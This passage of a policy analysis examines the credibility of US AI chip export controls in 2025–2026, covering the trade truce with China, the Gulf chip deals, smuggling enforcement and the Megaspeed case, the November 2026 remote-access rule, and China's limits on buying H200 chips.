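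The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) gives no security reason for the change. BIS also put off considering public comments on the original rule until a later rulemaking. An exporter can learn from the notice when the rule might return, but not whether BIS still thinks the loophole is dangerous, and would do better to follow the trade talks.

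China matched the extension on November 9, prolonging the pause in its October 2025 controls to January 10, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reports that China also extended its suspension of tariffs, port fees and measures against certain American companies. The article quotes Chinese experts urging Washington to stop using new restrictions as bargaining leverage.

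These short, matching extensions provide limited assurance. Neither government has to trust the other for long, because each can quickly restore its own restrictions if the other cheats. But two months is too short for a company to plan a supply chain around, and listed Chinese firms can keep buying through their subsidiaries throughout.

### The Beijing summit

Trump went to Beijing in May 2026 with Huang as a late addition to his delegation. Neither government announced any chip terms. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said, "We did not talk about chip export controls at the meeting," and added that China would decide whether to approve H200 purchases, according to Bloomberg Government's *Greer* (2026). Trump also said at first that the issue "didn't come up," according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai. He added that China hadn't approved H200 purchases because it wanted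 to develop its own chips.

If these accounts are complete, Washington had little left to offer on the H200. Beijing had no reason to make a concession for the hundreds of thousands of chips that BIS had already licensed. It was also restricting imports of the chips itself, and a government that isn't sure it wants a product will concede little for permission to buy it. Access to Blackwell chips might have been worth more to China, but there is no public sign that Trump offered it.

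The summit did produce other trade commitments. According to *The Xi-Trump Summit* (Huld, 2026), the White House said China would buy 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion of American farm goods a year through 2028. China confirmed an expansion of farm trade but not the $17 billion figure. By September, Bessent was saying that those purchases were behind schedule, although China was meeting its separate commitment to buy soybeans.

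The two governments also described the minerals talks differently. The White House said China would address American concerns about rare earth shortages, but China's own summaries didn't mention rare earths. The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) read the omission as a possible attempt to keep negotiating leverage. Asked about the issue a few days later, China's commerce ministry said only that it was reviewing applications that met its rules and was willing to work with the United States. Washington would find it hard to show that China had broken such a loosely worded promise.

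The Asia Group, a consulting firm, also described an existing American freeze on new tariffs, new export controls, additions to restricted lists and arms sales to Taiwan. The firm was unsure whether Washington had committed to continuing the freeze. A lasting freeze on new controls could weaken chip controls more than any single license, because they need frequent updates, as they did after Nvidia designed the A800 and H800.

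### Tightening during the truce

BIS tightened the chip controls before the truce ended. On November 16, 2026, days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, it issued a rule requiring licenses for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and several other countries. The rule also requires data center operators to get a license before offering Chinese clients large amounts of computing power. Beijing expressed "strong dissatisfaction" the next day (Ganglani, 2026, *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*).

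The truce survived at least the first few weeks. People's Daily's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reported that on November 24 China extended another suspension, of its near-total ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, until January 27, 2027. This is some evidence, though not strong, that Washington can bargain over trade and still strengthen its chip controls. Beijing may just have been carrying out what it agreed to before the rule appeared, and it could still respond when the January deadlines arrive.

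*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the Shenzhen meeting left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. Scott Kennedy of CSIS told Ganglani that the two sides might negotiate right up to the deadline. Analysts cited in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) thought Trump had gained little from his three summits with Xi that year. They may be right, but a main American aim of the truce was to keep rare earths flowing, and the lack of drama is a partial success in that respect.

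The bargains with Beijing have so far involved mostly secondary controls and have not included the ban on Blackwell chips. The H20 is the clearest case of a chip control being traded, if Ray Wang is right that its release was part of the 2025 truce. Supporters of bargaining can point out that Washington kept its most valuable control. Critics can answer that the Affiliates Rule mattered too, because a ban on selling to a listed company is less effective if its subsidiaries can buy the chips.

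### The Gulf deals

In the Gulf, Washington is dealing with buyers it wants as partners. The main security concerns are diversion to China and remote access by Chinese companies.

The most successful bargain there came before the 2025 deals. In December 2023 the chief executive of G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, told the Financial Times that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it couldn't work with both sides. Four months later Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, along with security commitments that both governments supported. G42 had reason to think it could lose American technology if it kept its Chinese ties and get more if it dropped them. Its concession also directly addressed the security concern.

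In the 2025 deals, investment became a much larger part of what the United States got in return for access to chips. During Trump's visit in May, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a 5-gigawatt data center campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement that would let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. The Emirates agreed to build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates. They also agreed to align their security rules with American ones to prevent diversion.

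The matching data centers have a security purpose, since they help keep the largest share of computing power in the United States. But most of the money in the general investment pledges, even if it arrives, will do nothing to stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Abu Dhabi. The Emirates promised in March 2025 to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. That is $140 billion a year, roughly a quarter of Emirati annual output, so the figure is better treated as an ambition than as a payment.

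Washington released the chips gradually. In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department had issued the first licenses under the Emirati agreement, for American companies' projects rather than G42's, after the Emirates had made plans for matching investment. On November 19 the department authorized G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements. G42's limit was about a third of the 100,000 chips a year in the reported May terms.

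Releasing chips in batches makes a bargain easier to enforce. A Gulf company that gives Chinese users access to its chips could lose its next shipment, and a data center that can't get new chips will soon fall behind. Washington has a reason to keep approving sales while the investment and cooperation continue. Chips already delivered are harder to control, so the arrangement relies on inspectors noticing a problem before too many have arrived.

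Tying licenses to investment weakens this arrangement. If officials delay a secure project because the investment papers aren't ready, or rush a less secure one because the money has arrived, buyers learn that good security isn't enough and may not even be necessary. A country without a large sovereign wealth fund might reasonably wonder what it would have to offer for the same access.

### The same authority used against an American company

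Washington can also use export controls to restrict an American AI company's own products. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used them to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary system of government access to new models before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argued that the result was a licensing system in practice. The 19-day withdrawal reminded AI companies that officials who can quickly grant an exception can impose a restriction just as quickly. That makes officials' threats against a company more credible, but it also makes their promises to leave it alone harder to believe.

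## Is enforcement consistent enough to deter smuggling?

Smugglers care less about trade deals and license fees than about whether American officials will catch and punish them. Prosecutors have brought several large smuggling cases since 2025, but former officials say many others stalled in the Commerce Department.

### The smuggler's calculation

Suppose a deal earns a smuggler G if it succeeds and costs him F if the authorities punish him, and let p be the chance of punishment. On average, smuggling pays when

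(1 − p)G > pF

If a smuggler would gain $10 million by escaping punishment and lose $50 million if punished, his expected gain equals his expected loss when the chance of punishment is one in six. The chance has to reach that level to deter him.

Officials may detect a deal and then drop the case for lack of evidence, staff or interest. If they drop half their cases, they have to detect one deal in three to punish one in six. If they follow through on fewer than one case in six, they can't punish one deal in six even if they detect every deal.

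Larger penalties can make up for a low chance of punishment. Doubling F to $100 million lowers the required p to one in 11. But a shell company with $2 million in the bank can't lose more than that, so its F is effectively $2 million, and p would have to reach five in six. Prison is the main threat to the people behind such a company, but a weak one if they live where American police can't arrest them.

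Slow enforcement also favors smugglers. *5G CATS* (2026), a paper on tracking chips, describes an August 2025 case in which federal prosecutors in Los Angeles accused two Chinese nationals of shipping Nvidia chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia from October 2022 to July 2025. Even if punishment is certain, a smuggler who earns $10 million on each of six deals before his arrest is still $10 million ahead after a $50 million penalty, unless the courts also recover his earnings.

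Deterrence depends on how large smugglers believe the risk to be. Fortune (2026) quotes messages from court records in which an alleged conspirator wanted references to China deleted, then assured a partner that "no one can hold it as evidence against us." Investigators obtained the messages anyway. Enforcement can't do much to deter people who underestimate the risk that badly, though it can still shut down their operations.

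### Do penalties change behavior?

The best evidence comes from the Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which enforces US economic sanctions. In *Going Fishing versus Hunting Whales*, Early and Preble (2020) examined how OFAC's enforcement cases from 2003 to 2018 began and what determined the fines. OFAC brought many cases with small fines under President George W. Bush ("fishing") and fewer cases with very large fines under President Obama ("whale-hunting").

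According to CNAS, OFAC took 153 enforcement actions against companies in 2003 and seven in 2018, while the average penalty rose from $22,858 to about $8.2 million. These figures imply that total penalties grew about 16-fold, from about $3.5 million to $57.6 million, while the number of cases fell by 95%.

A 2007 law made OFAC's change in enforcement strategy possible by removing the ceiling on penalties and letting fines for separate breaches add up (Portela 2021, *Article Review 147*). OFAC's attention also moved from small firms trading with Cuba to international banks doing business with Iran. Early and Preble's study mainly explains why the strategy changed, so it doesn't establish how much either approach deterred violations.

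In *Does Punishing Sanctions Busters Work?*, Early and Peterson (2022) compared OFAC's penalties to US trade with sanctioned countries from 2003 to 2015 and found that enforcement reduced that trade in several ways. They attribute this to firms responding to both the risk of a penalty and the disruption it causes.

The effect seems to reach foreign firms too. *The Enforcement of U.S. Economic Sanctions and Global De-risking Behavior* (Early and Peterson, 2024) found that, over the same years, trade between sanctioned countries and countries other than the United States also declined significantly after American enforcement, even when OFAC had penalized somebody with no connection to either country. Firms apparently saw others penalized and withdrew from business that might have been legal.

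These results are encouraging for chip controls, but the 2024 result is a correlation, and Washington may punish violators most when it is also putting other pressure on a country. Trade statistics also measure smuggling poorly. If a fine drives an honest exporter out of a market and a front company takes over, recorded trade falls but the goods may still arrive.

The research therefore applies best to companies with a lot to lose in the United States, such as chipmakers, server manufacturers, cloud companies and banks. These companies can also help enforce the controls by refusing doubtful customers. BIS tells exporters that they can't escape liability by avoiding bad news about a buyer. Such "self-blinding" would count against them in an enforcement case, according to a letter about diverted servers published by the Senate Banking Committee. Large fines are less likely to deter small resellers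 who can close one company and open another, and catching them takes many cases.

### How many chips get through

CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips made up 10% of the training compute China acquired that year, with a plausible range of 1% to 40%. The range is wide because the estimate extrapolates from known cases.

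A later estimate is much higher, partly because it covers more years. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) put the total smuggled through the end of 2025 at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with 90% confidence. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a close relative of the H200. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total AI computing power and about two-thirds of the capacity that BIS had licensed for sale to China by May 2026.

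China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but it isn't proof, because two countries' customs figures often differ for other reasons, such as how they value goods or record shipments that pass through a third port.

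Epoch AI also counted the chips for which indictments and investigative reporting provide direct evidence of diversion, and found nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 45% of its median estimate of smuggled chips, or about 18% of its highest. If that share were the detection rate, it would exceed the one-in-three threshold in the example above under the median estimate but not under the highest.

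Judging by the figures, outsiders seem to discover a fair amount of smuggling eventually. But a newspaper investigation can't punish smugglers, and evidence that appears two years after a shipment is too late to stop it. Deterrence therefore depends on how often the government acts on what it and others discover.

### The prosecutions

The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) made the case for the government's enforcement record in a joint statement on November 16, 2026. They said that prosecutors under the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six investigations with smuggling "billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors," and that monetary penalties in export control cases had risen eighteen-fold since the Biden administration.

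Several of the cases are large. The news site CyberScoop reported that Hao Global, an American company, and Alan Hao Hsu pleaded guilty over a scheme that sold $160 million of Nvidia chips to Chinese businesses. On October 1, 2026, federal agents arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a California server business. According to *5G CATS*, the indictment alleges that he sent more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore, using false paperwork about the final customer.

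These cases make it hard to argue that the government stopped enforcing the controls. A reseller who read about them would learn that prosecutors can trace a smuggling route through two countries and that the people involved risk prison.

The penalty figure is weaker evidence because it covers all export control cases, not just chips, and the departments gave no amounts, dates or number of cases. At OFAC, total fines have risen about as much while the number of cases fell sharply. An eighteen-fold rise could come from a few very large settlements, which might make big exporters careful, but small smugglers would learn little from them about their own chances of being caught.

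The government also made it harder to persuade anyone that chip smuggling is a grave crime by allowing a version of the same trade on the day it announced a crackdown. In December 2025, President Trump approved H200 sales to China hours after the Justice Department announced action against a network smuggling the same chips, according to a letter from senators that the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published. The two decisions don't conflict legally, since licensed chips are tested and sold to named buyers.

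### Cases that stalled

Former officials describe a very different record inside Commerce, where BIS agents normally investigate export violations. One source said in CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (December 3, 2026) that chip-smuggling cases "died inside Commerce." According to further excerpts from the report in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026), dozens of investigations into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China nearly stopped in 2025, and agents grew so frustrated by interference from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and others that they began passing cases to the FBI.

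These claims rest on insiders, some of whom may have been unhappy with Lutnick for other reasons. In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026), former employees also complained of "chaos" and micromanagement. The delays may therefore have a less sinister cause, which is that senior officials insisted on reviewing everything. The reason for the delays makes little difference to a smuggler. The Commerce Department says it has been "aggressively enforcing its rules."

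Both accounts could be largely true. Some prosecutions may have gone ahead because agents took the cases to the FBI, and others because the cases were too far along for anyone at Commerce to stop. The joint statement gives the number of investigations that led to charges but not how many the government opened, paused or closed, which we would need to estimate p.

As a rough illustration, if "dozens" means 36 stalled investigations and six others led to charges, then one investigation in seven led to charges. In the earlier example, that rate would be too low to deter smuggling even if BIS detected every shipment. The real rate could be much higher, because the FBI may still bring charges in the stalled cases and some of the suspects may be innocent.

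### Megaspeed

The dispute has centered on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company that BIS suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Most of the official dates come from the joint statement. The claims about Nvidia's contact with investigators come from a New York Times report, summarized in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Howard Lutnick’s Nvidia testimony* (Mollman, 2026) reports later testimony and a denial from Commerce.

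| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation after noticing suspicious activity | Joint statement |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | Joint statement |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list; BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspect the company and interview its chief executive | Joint statement |
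| August 2025 | Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, contacts the BIS investigators | Teter's testimony |
| August 2025 | Teter tells them that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler has given Nvidia permission to do so | New York Times report; a Commerce official denies that Kessler explicitly authorized the contact beforehand |
| After June 2025 | The Justice Department takes the lead in a criminal investigation | Joint statement |
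| Later in 2025 | Commerce pauses its own work at the Justice Department's request | Unnamed officials |
| November 23, 2026 | BIS puts Megaspeed on the Entity List | BIS rule |

The agents declined to meet Teter and forwarded his emails to Kessler. According to a Commerce official, Kessler replied that they should keep handling the case "strictly by the book." Some officials still thought the contact broke procedure and could taint the case. Teter testified that he had learned that Singapore had questioned Megaspeed's chief executive, and that he wanted to know what was happening and whether Nvidia could provide information. He said he didn't believe he had encouraged Commerce to list the company or discouraged it from doing so.

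None of this shows that Nvidia got the investigation moved. The Justice Department prosecutes export crimes, so taking over a serious case and asking another agency to stand back would be normal. A company's lawyer may also properly call investigators who have requested the company's records. But the alleged use of Kessler's name is questionable, because agents who hear that their boss approves of a call may reasonably wonder what else he wants them to do.

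The seventeen-month wait between the inspection and the Entity List decision is better documented. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department, State and Defense had all spent months urging Commerce to act, and Trump said of Lutnick that "he might have delayed it," according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) and Mollman.

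A criminal investigation can be a good reason to delay a listing, since a listing alerts the suspect. But Megaspeed already knew it was being investigated, because agents had inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive. Nvidia's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed limited the damage from the delay, though a listing would have warned other suppliers and resellers. Stephen Wilcox, a former BIS official, told Newsweek that BIS should have listed the company when the investigation began. That seems too early, because it would allow BIS to cut a company off on suspicion alone.

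Singapore asked the United States for help in September 2025 and complained that it had received "limited information or assistance," according to Public Trust Tracker. Singaporean police can reach people and records that American agents can't, so poor cooperation makes punishment less likely in both countries.

BIS eventually added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. They now need a license for any item covered by US export rules, and BIS will review applications under a presumption of denial. In the listing, BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out. Prosecutors have announced no charges, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

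The delay may also have had little to do with Nvidia. In July 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Lutnick and Kessler that BIS had added nobody to the Entity List since October 9, 2025 (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). The letter also mentions four additions in 2026, so the exact count is unclear, but either figure is far below the 465 entries BIS added in 2023. Warren also cited a Reuters report that officials had held off listing more than 100 companies they considered security risks. A general freeze, perhaps to protect the trade truce with China, could explain the Megaspeed delay and would mean that the problem extended well beyond one company.

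### Lutnick's testimony

Lutnick pulled out of a December 10 Senate Banking Committee hearing, then agreed to testify after the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, threatened to compel him. On December 2 the committee announced a sworn, transcribed interview for December 17, which CNBC reported would be behind closed doors (Stanciuc, 2026, *Lutnick looks forward to ‘clearing the air’ on Nvidia on 17 December*). After criticism of that format, he agreed to appear in public on that date (Faisal, 2026, *Lutnick Agrees to Public Testimony on Nvidia Chips*).

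As of December 8, senators of both parties wanted to know why Commerce took so long over Megaspeed and whether Nvidia influenced the investigators. Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said something had gone "badly wrong" inside the department. The White House says Trump has complete confidence in Lutnick, and a Commerce spokesperson said Lutnick looked forward to "clearing the air." He would help the senators most by giving them a count of the chip investigations that Commerce has opened, referred, paused and closed since January 2025.

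### A year of doubt about Chinese subsidiaries

Unclear rules can protect violators, just as dropped cases can, because prosecutors generally have to prove that a defendant willfully broke the law. That is difficult if lawyers couldn't agree on what the law required.

BIS created this kind of doubt in May 2025, when it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. It promised a replacement, but for 18 months it neither issued one nor formally withdrew the rule. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule had restated or absorbed some earlier requirements, so companies couldn't be sure which of those still applied.

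The most serious question was whether sales to overseas subsidiaries of Chinese firms needed a license. If a Beijing company's Malaysian subsidiary ordered Nvidia chips for a data center near Kuala Lumpur, the chips would never enter China, so the need for a license depended on whether BIS still controlled sales to Chinese-headquartered companies wherever they operated. BIS issued guidance on May 31, 2026, clarifying that it did. For about a year before that, sellers could argue that they didn't need a license. Warren's letter cites reporting that loopholes left by the missing replacement may have let an unknown number of advanced chips reach Beijing.

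John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), wrote in an August letter to Kessler that the Chinese firm Sophgo had diverted about $500 million of wafers to Huawei, which was under a strict US export ban. Sophgo, he wrote, ordered the wafers from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in 2023 and 2024 as if for its own products. BIS responded in January 2025 with the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which requires manufacturers to presume that chips made with fairly advanced processes are restricted AI chips unless an exception applies.

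The worldwide license requirement behind that presumption first appeared in the Diffusion Rule, so a manufacturer could argue that BIS had stopped enforcing both the requirement and the presumption. Moolenaar believed that TSMC and others had kept following the stricter reading, so the harm may have been small. A possible $1 billion penalty over the Huawei chips gave TSMC good reason to be careful, which fits the research on large firms. A manufacturer with less to lose might have chosen the looser reading of the announcement.

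### The rule of November 19, 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of this gap with an interim rule that took effect on November 19. It formally rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule, restores earlier license requirements, and narrows the ways manufacturers can overcome the presumption about advanced chips. According to the agency's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is an odd thing for BIS to announce. The announcement came days after Bessent publicly blamed Commerce for the delay over Megaspeed, and it suggests companies will have to watch more than one department to predict chip policy.

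The main change restricts remote access to advanced chips, which Chinese companies could previously rent abroad with little interference. A company now needs a license to export or transfer these chips anywhere if it knows that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. The same applies if the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered there.

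"Significant" means more than 12 million total processing performance (TPP). The threshold is equivalent to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,831 ≈ 758 H200s

or about 214 of Nvidia's B300s, using the inferred TPP of 56,000. That is enough to train small models or serve a modest business, but xAI's Colossus cluster had about 300 times as many chips. It is also about a hundredth of the 75,000 H200s that US officials reportedly considered letting each Chinese company buy outright.

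BIS adds up the computing power of "linked" data centers, which share work as a single system, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading one cluster over several buildings. A Chinese firm might still get 7,000 H200s by renting 700 from each of ten unrelated operators. Training one large model across separate sites is slower and harder than training it in one place, but the separation would matter much less for running many copies of a finished model.

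The rule also covers later changes in use. If an operator buys chips for local customers and then rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold, it needs a license for the change even if it took no part in the original export. But the requirement depends on what the operator knows, so a Chinese customer can still get around it by hiding behind a front company. Enforcement will depend on whether operators verify their customers' identities and whether BIS checks that they do.

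The rule adds license requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion. Buyers with American headquarters or parents are exempt, though exporters must report those sales. Malaysia and Singapore appear as transit points in most of the smuggling cases above, so the choice has a clear security basis. The direction of policy over the year was less clear. In July, according to Warren, BIS gave the Emirati company G42 license-free access to advanced chips despite concerns about diversion.

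Data centers that already provide significant computing power to Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, to get a license. Those that continue without one after that "face future export restrictions." This is a sensible threat, because an operator that can't buy new chips will soon lose customers. But BIS will accept comments on the rule until January 19, which leaves operators less than a month before the deadline. BIS would also have to decide their applications faster than it often has recently.

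The rule's treatment of past conduct could discourage operators from applying for licenses. It makes what Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data center projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. If BIS considers some of those arrangements illegal, an operator that applies for a license may be handing over evidence against itself. An operator whose lawyers told it in 2025 that the service was legal might prefer to stop it quietly, or to continue without a license and hope to avoid penalties. BIS could reduce the problem by promising leniency to operators that come forward.

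### Fewer people to do the work

A wider rule needs people to administer it, and BIS's licensing staff had already shrunk by nearly a fifth. The Commerce Department lost about 20% of its employees overall, according to Warren's letter. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reports that dozens of experienced employees left BIS while the agency was also taking on investigations to support new tariffs. These figures mostly describe licensing and don't show how many enforcement agents BIS has. In his letter, Moolenaar welcomed the agency's plans to expand enforcement.

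Losing licensing officers still affects smuggling. Officers see buyers' names before the chips ship, and an experienced officer may recognize a front company that a new one would miss. Having fewer officers also slows legal sales. The average application took 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023, and BIS processed about 20% fewer applications than its 2019 to 2023 average, by Warren's account. A legitimate buyer in Malaysia who once needed no license now has to wait for one, and the longer the wait, the more a reseller with chips in stock can charge.

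## How have China, allied governments and companies responded?

China, allied governments and companies leave records of their decisions, so their responses are easier to study than smuggling. If deals and uneven enforcement have made the controls less credible, we would expect Chinese firms to delay switching to domestic chips, allies to loosen their own restrictions or refuse new ones, and companies to work harder to win exceptions than to comply. Some companies have behaved this way, but China mostly hasn't, and the evidence on allies is mixed.

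### China and the H20

Chinese firms that expect Washington to keep relaxing its rules have a reason to wait for Nvidia's chips, so they should have resumed buying when Washington reopened H20 sales in July 2025.

Nvidia sold far fewer H20 chips to China after receiving export licenses than it had before Washington blocked them. It sold $4.6 billion worth in the quarter that ended in April 2025, even though the block took effect partway through, and about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told investors that large orders "never materialized" because of "geopolitical issues and the increasingly competitive market in China," according to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025).

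Beijing had discouraged the purchases. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had hidden features for tracking or disabling it, and in August officials pressed companies to avoid the chip. In its August 2026 quarterly report, Nvidia traces the accusation to American bills that would require such features and denies that its chips have any. The Financial Times reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted" had also offended senior Chinese officials.

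In September 2025 China's antitrust regulator provisionally found that Nvidia had broken the terms on which China approved its purchase of Mellanox, a networking company, by selling degraded products in China. Nvidia sold those products to comply with American export controls, so complying with the controls can get the company into trouble with Chinese regulators.

Chinese companies did buy AMD's equivalent chip, the MI308, spending about $390 million on it in the last quarter of 2025. Beijing may have worried less about AMD because of its small share of the Chinese market, or may have eased its pressure by then.

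Chinese officials may have turned down the H20 because they expected Washington to reverse itself again, after it had changed policy twice in about three months. They may also have wanted to protect Huawei's sales whatever Washington did. The first explanation would mean that they doubted American permission would last, which is a different problem from doubting an American ban.

### Beijing's limits on the H200

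The H200 is a better test because Chinese companies clearly want it. By late October 2026, sellers in China were asking more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

Although the US has licensed sales of the chip, Beijing has rationed it by issuing import licenses case by case. James reported in August that each company must keep outside mainland China most of the chips that the US has licensed for it.

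| Measure | Number of H200s | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| American licenses by May 2026 | about 580,000 | House committee records |
| Chinese approvals expected in July 2026 | under 200,000 | The Information, cited by AsiaOne |
| Sales to China, late July to late October 2026 | about 96,000 | Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales, at an assumed $25,000 a chip |
| Chips waiting in Hong Kong, November 2026 | about 600,000 | Two unnamed people cited by AsiaOne |

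The sales estimate fits other reporting. It comes to about 10,000 chips for each of the ten Chinese companies Washington had approved, and one of Reuters' sources said several large internet companies had each received about that many.

The Hong Kong figure is harder to believe. American rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so Nvidia would need licenses to ship the chips there and would owe the 25% tariff when they passed through the United States. At $25,000 each, 600,000 chips would be worth $15 billion and would have produced $3.75 billion in tariffs. That is about four times what American customs had assessed on this whole class of chips by early November. Nvidia would have owed the tariff even if it were storing the chips unsold in Hong Kong and had reported no revenue from them. The sources may have counted orders as well as chips in stock, or some of the stock may have arrived without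 a license.

Even without the Hong Kong stockpile, Beijing was evidently limiting H200 sales more than Washington was. BIS had licensed nearly three times as many chips as China reportedly planned to let in.

The two governments' rules together also make it harder for Chinese companies to use all the H200s they are allowed to buy. A company that may bring only a tenth of its 100,000 H200s to the mainland has to run the other 90,000 elsewhere. Since November 2026, data centers abroad have needed an American license to provide Chinese companies with more computing power than about 758 H200s supply. BIS could grant those licenses, but a Chinese buyer now needs several permissions from the two governments to use its full allowance.

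A university with close ties to the Chinese military bought H200s in October despite being on an American export blacklist, according to *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite U.S. blacklist, records show* (2026). It could have bought smuggled chips or licensed ones that someone resold.

### China's own chips

Chinese investment in domestic chips seems to have sped up after August 2025, which suggests that the country's planners still considered the controls credible. In September 2025 Huawei published a schedule of new AI chips through 2028. Bloomberg reported that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its leading Ascend 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, reported revenue of 2.9 billion yuan (about $400 million) for the first half of 2025, more than 40 times as much as a year earlier.

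Estimates of Chinese output vary a lot. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, well below what Bloomberg's figure implies. Counts also mix very different products, since a card for running small models may count the same as a chip for training large ones.

The Chinese government has also created customers for domestic suppliers. Reuters reported in late 2025 that officials had told state-funded data centers to use only Chinese AI chips, and had told chipmakers adding capacity to buy at least half their equipment from Chinese toolmakers. According to the market research firm IDC, Chinese suppliers sold about 40% of the AI accelerator cards bought in China in 2025, while Nvidia still sold more than half.

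The American deals did not cause most of this. China set up the third phase of its main chip investment fund, with 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion), in May 2024. Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan for cloud and AI infrastructure in February 2025, two months before Washington blocked the H20. As in the earlier example of a firm deciding whether to switch, subsidies and purchasing rules can make domestic chips worthwhile even for a company that expects Washington to loosen its controls.

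Planners would probably also invest this way if they thought the ban would last, or if they thought it would end but didn't trust the supply. The investment rules out only the simplest version of lost credibility, in which China sees the controls softening and invests less.

### Do sales keep China dependent?

The administration and Nvidia argue that selling chips to China keeps Chinese developers on American technology. Jensen Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country," according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Opponents reply that China will take the chips and build its own industry anyway.

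The dependence argument works only if Chinese firms want American chips and then buy fewer domestic ones. The price of H200 servers is good evidence of demand, but the firms don't decide alone how many to buy. The Information reported in July that Beijing intended to allow H200s for training AI models, where Chinese chips are weakest, but wanted companies to favor Chinese processors for inference (running the finished models).

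This policy lets China use American chips without giving up much of the market for its own. It may even help Huawei, since better models attract more users, and serving those users takes more inference chips.

That is close to what the opponents predicted, but the quantities have been much smaller than they feared. An estimated 96,000 H200s were sold in the autumn quarter, about a sixth of the number BIS had licensed by May. Beijing turned away a lot of computing power that its companies wanted, presumably because it thought a larger domestic industry was worth the delay.

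By 2026 Chinese suppliers had revenue, political support and a protected share of the market, and a few hundred thousand older Nvidia chips were unlikely to undo that. Defenders of sales can say that their argument was never fairly tested. If Washington had allowed unrestricted sales from 2022 on, Huawei might have found few customers, and Beijing might have found it too expensive to create them. That is possible, but it is an argument against the original controls.

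The best evidence for dependence is the demand for a weaker product that Nvidia can sell in China under the current rules. In October 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion. That is almost five times what Nvidia earned in the quarter to July from its whole edge computing business, which includes workstation cards. The companies may expect deliveries over a long period, or they may have ordered more than they expect to get.

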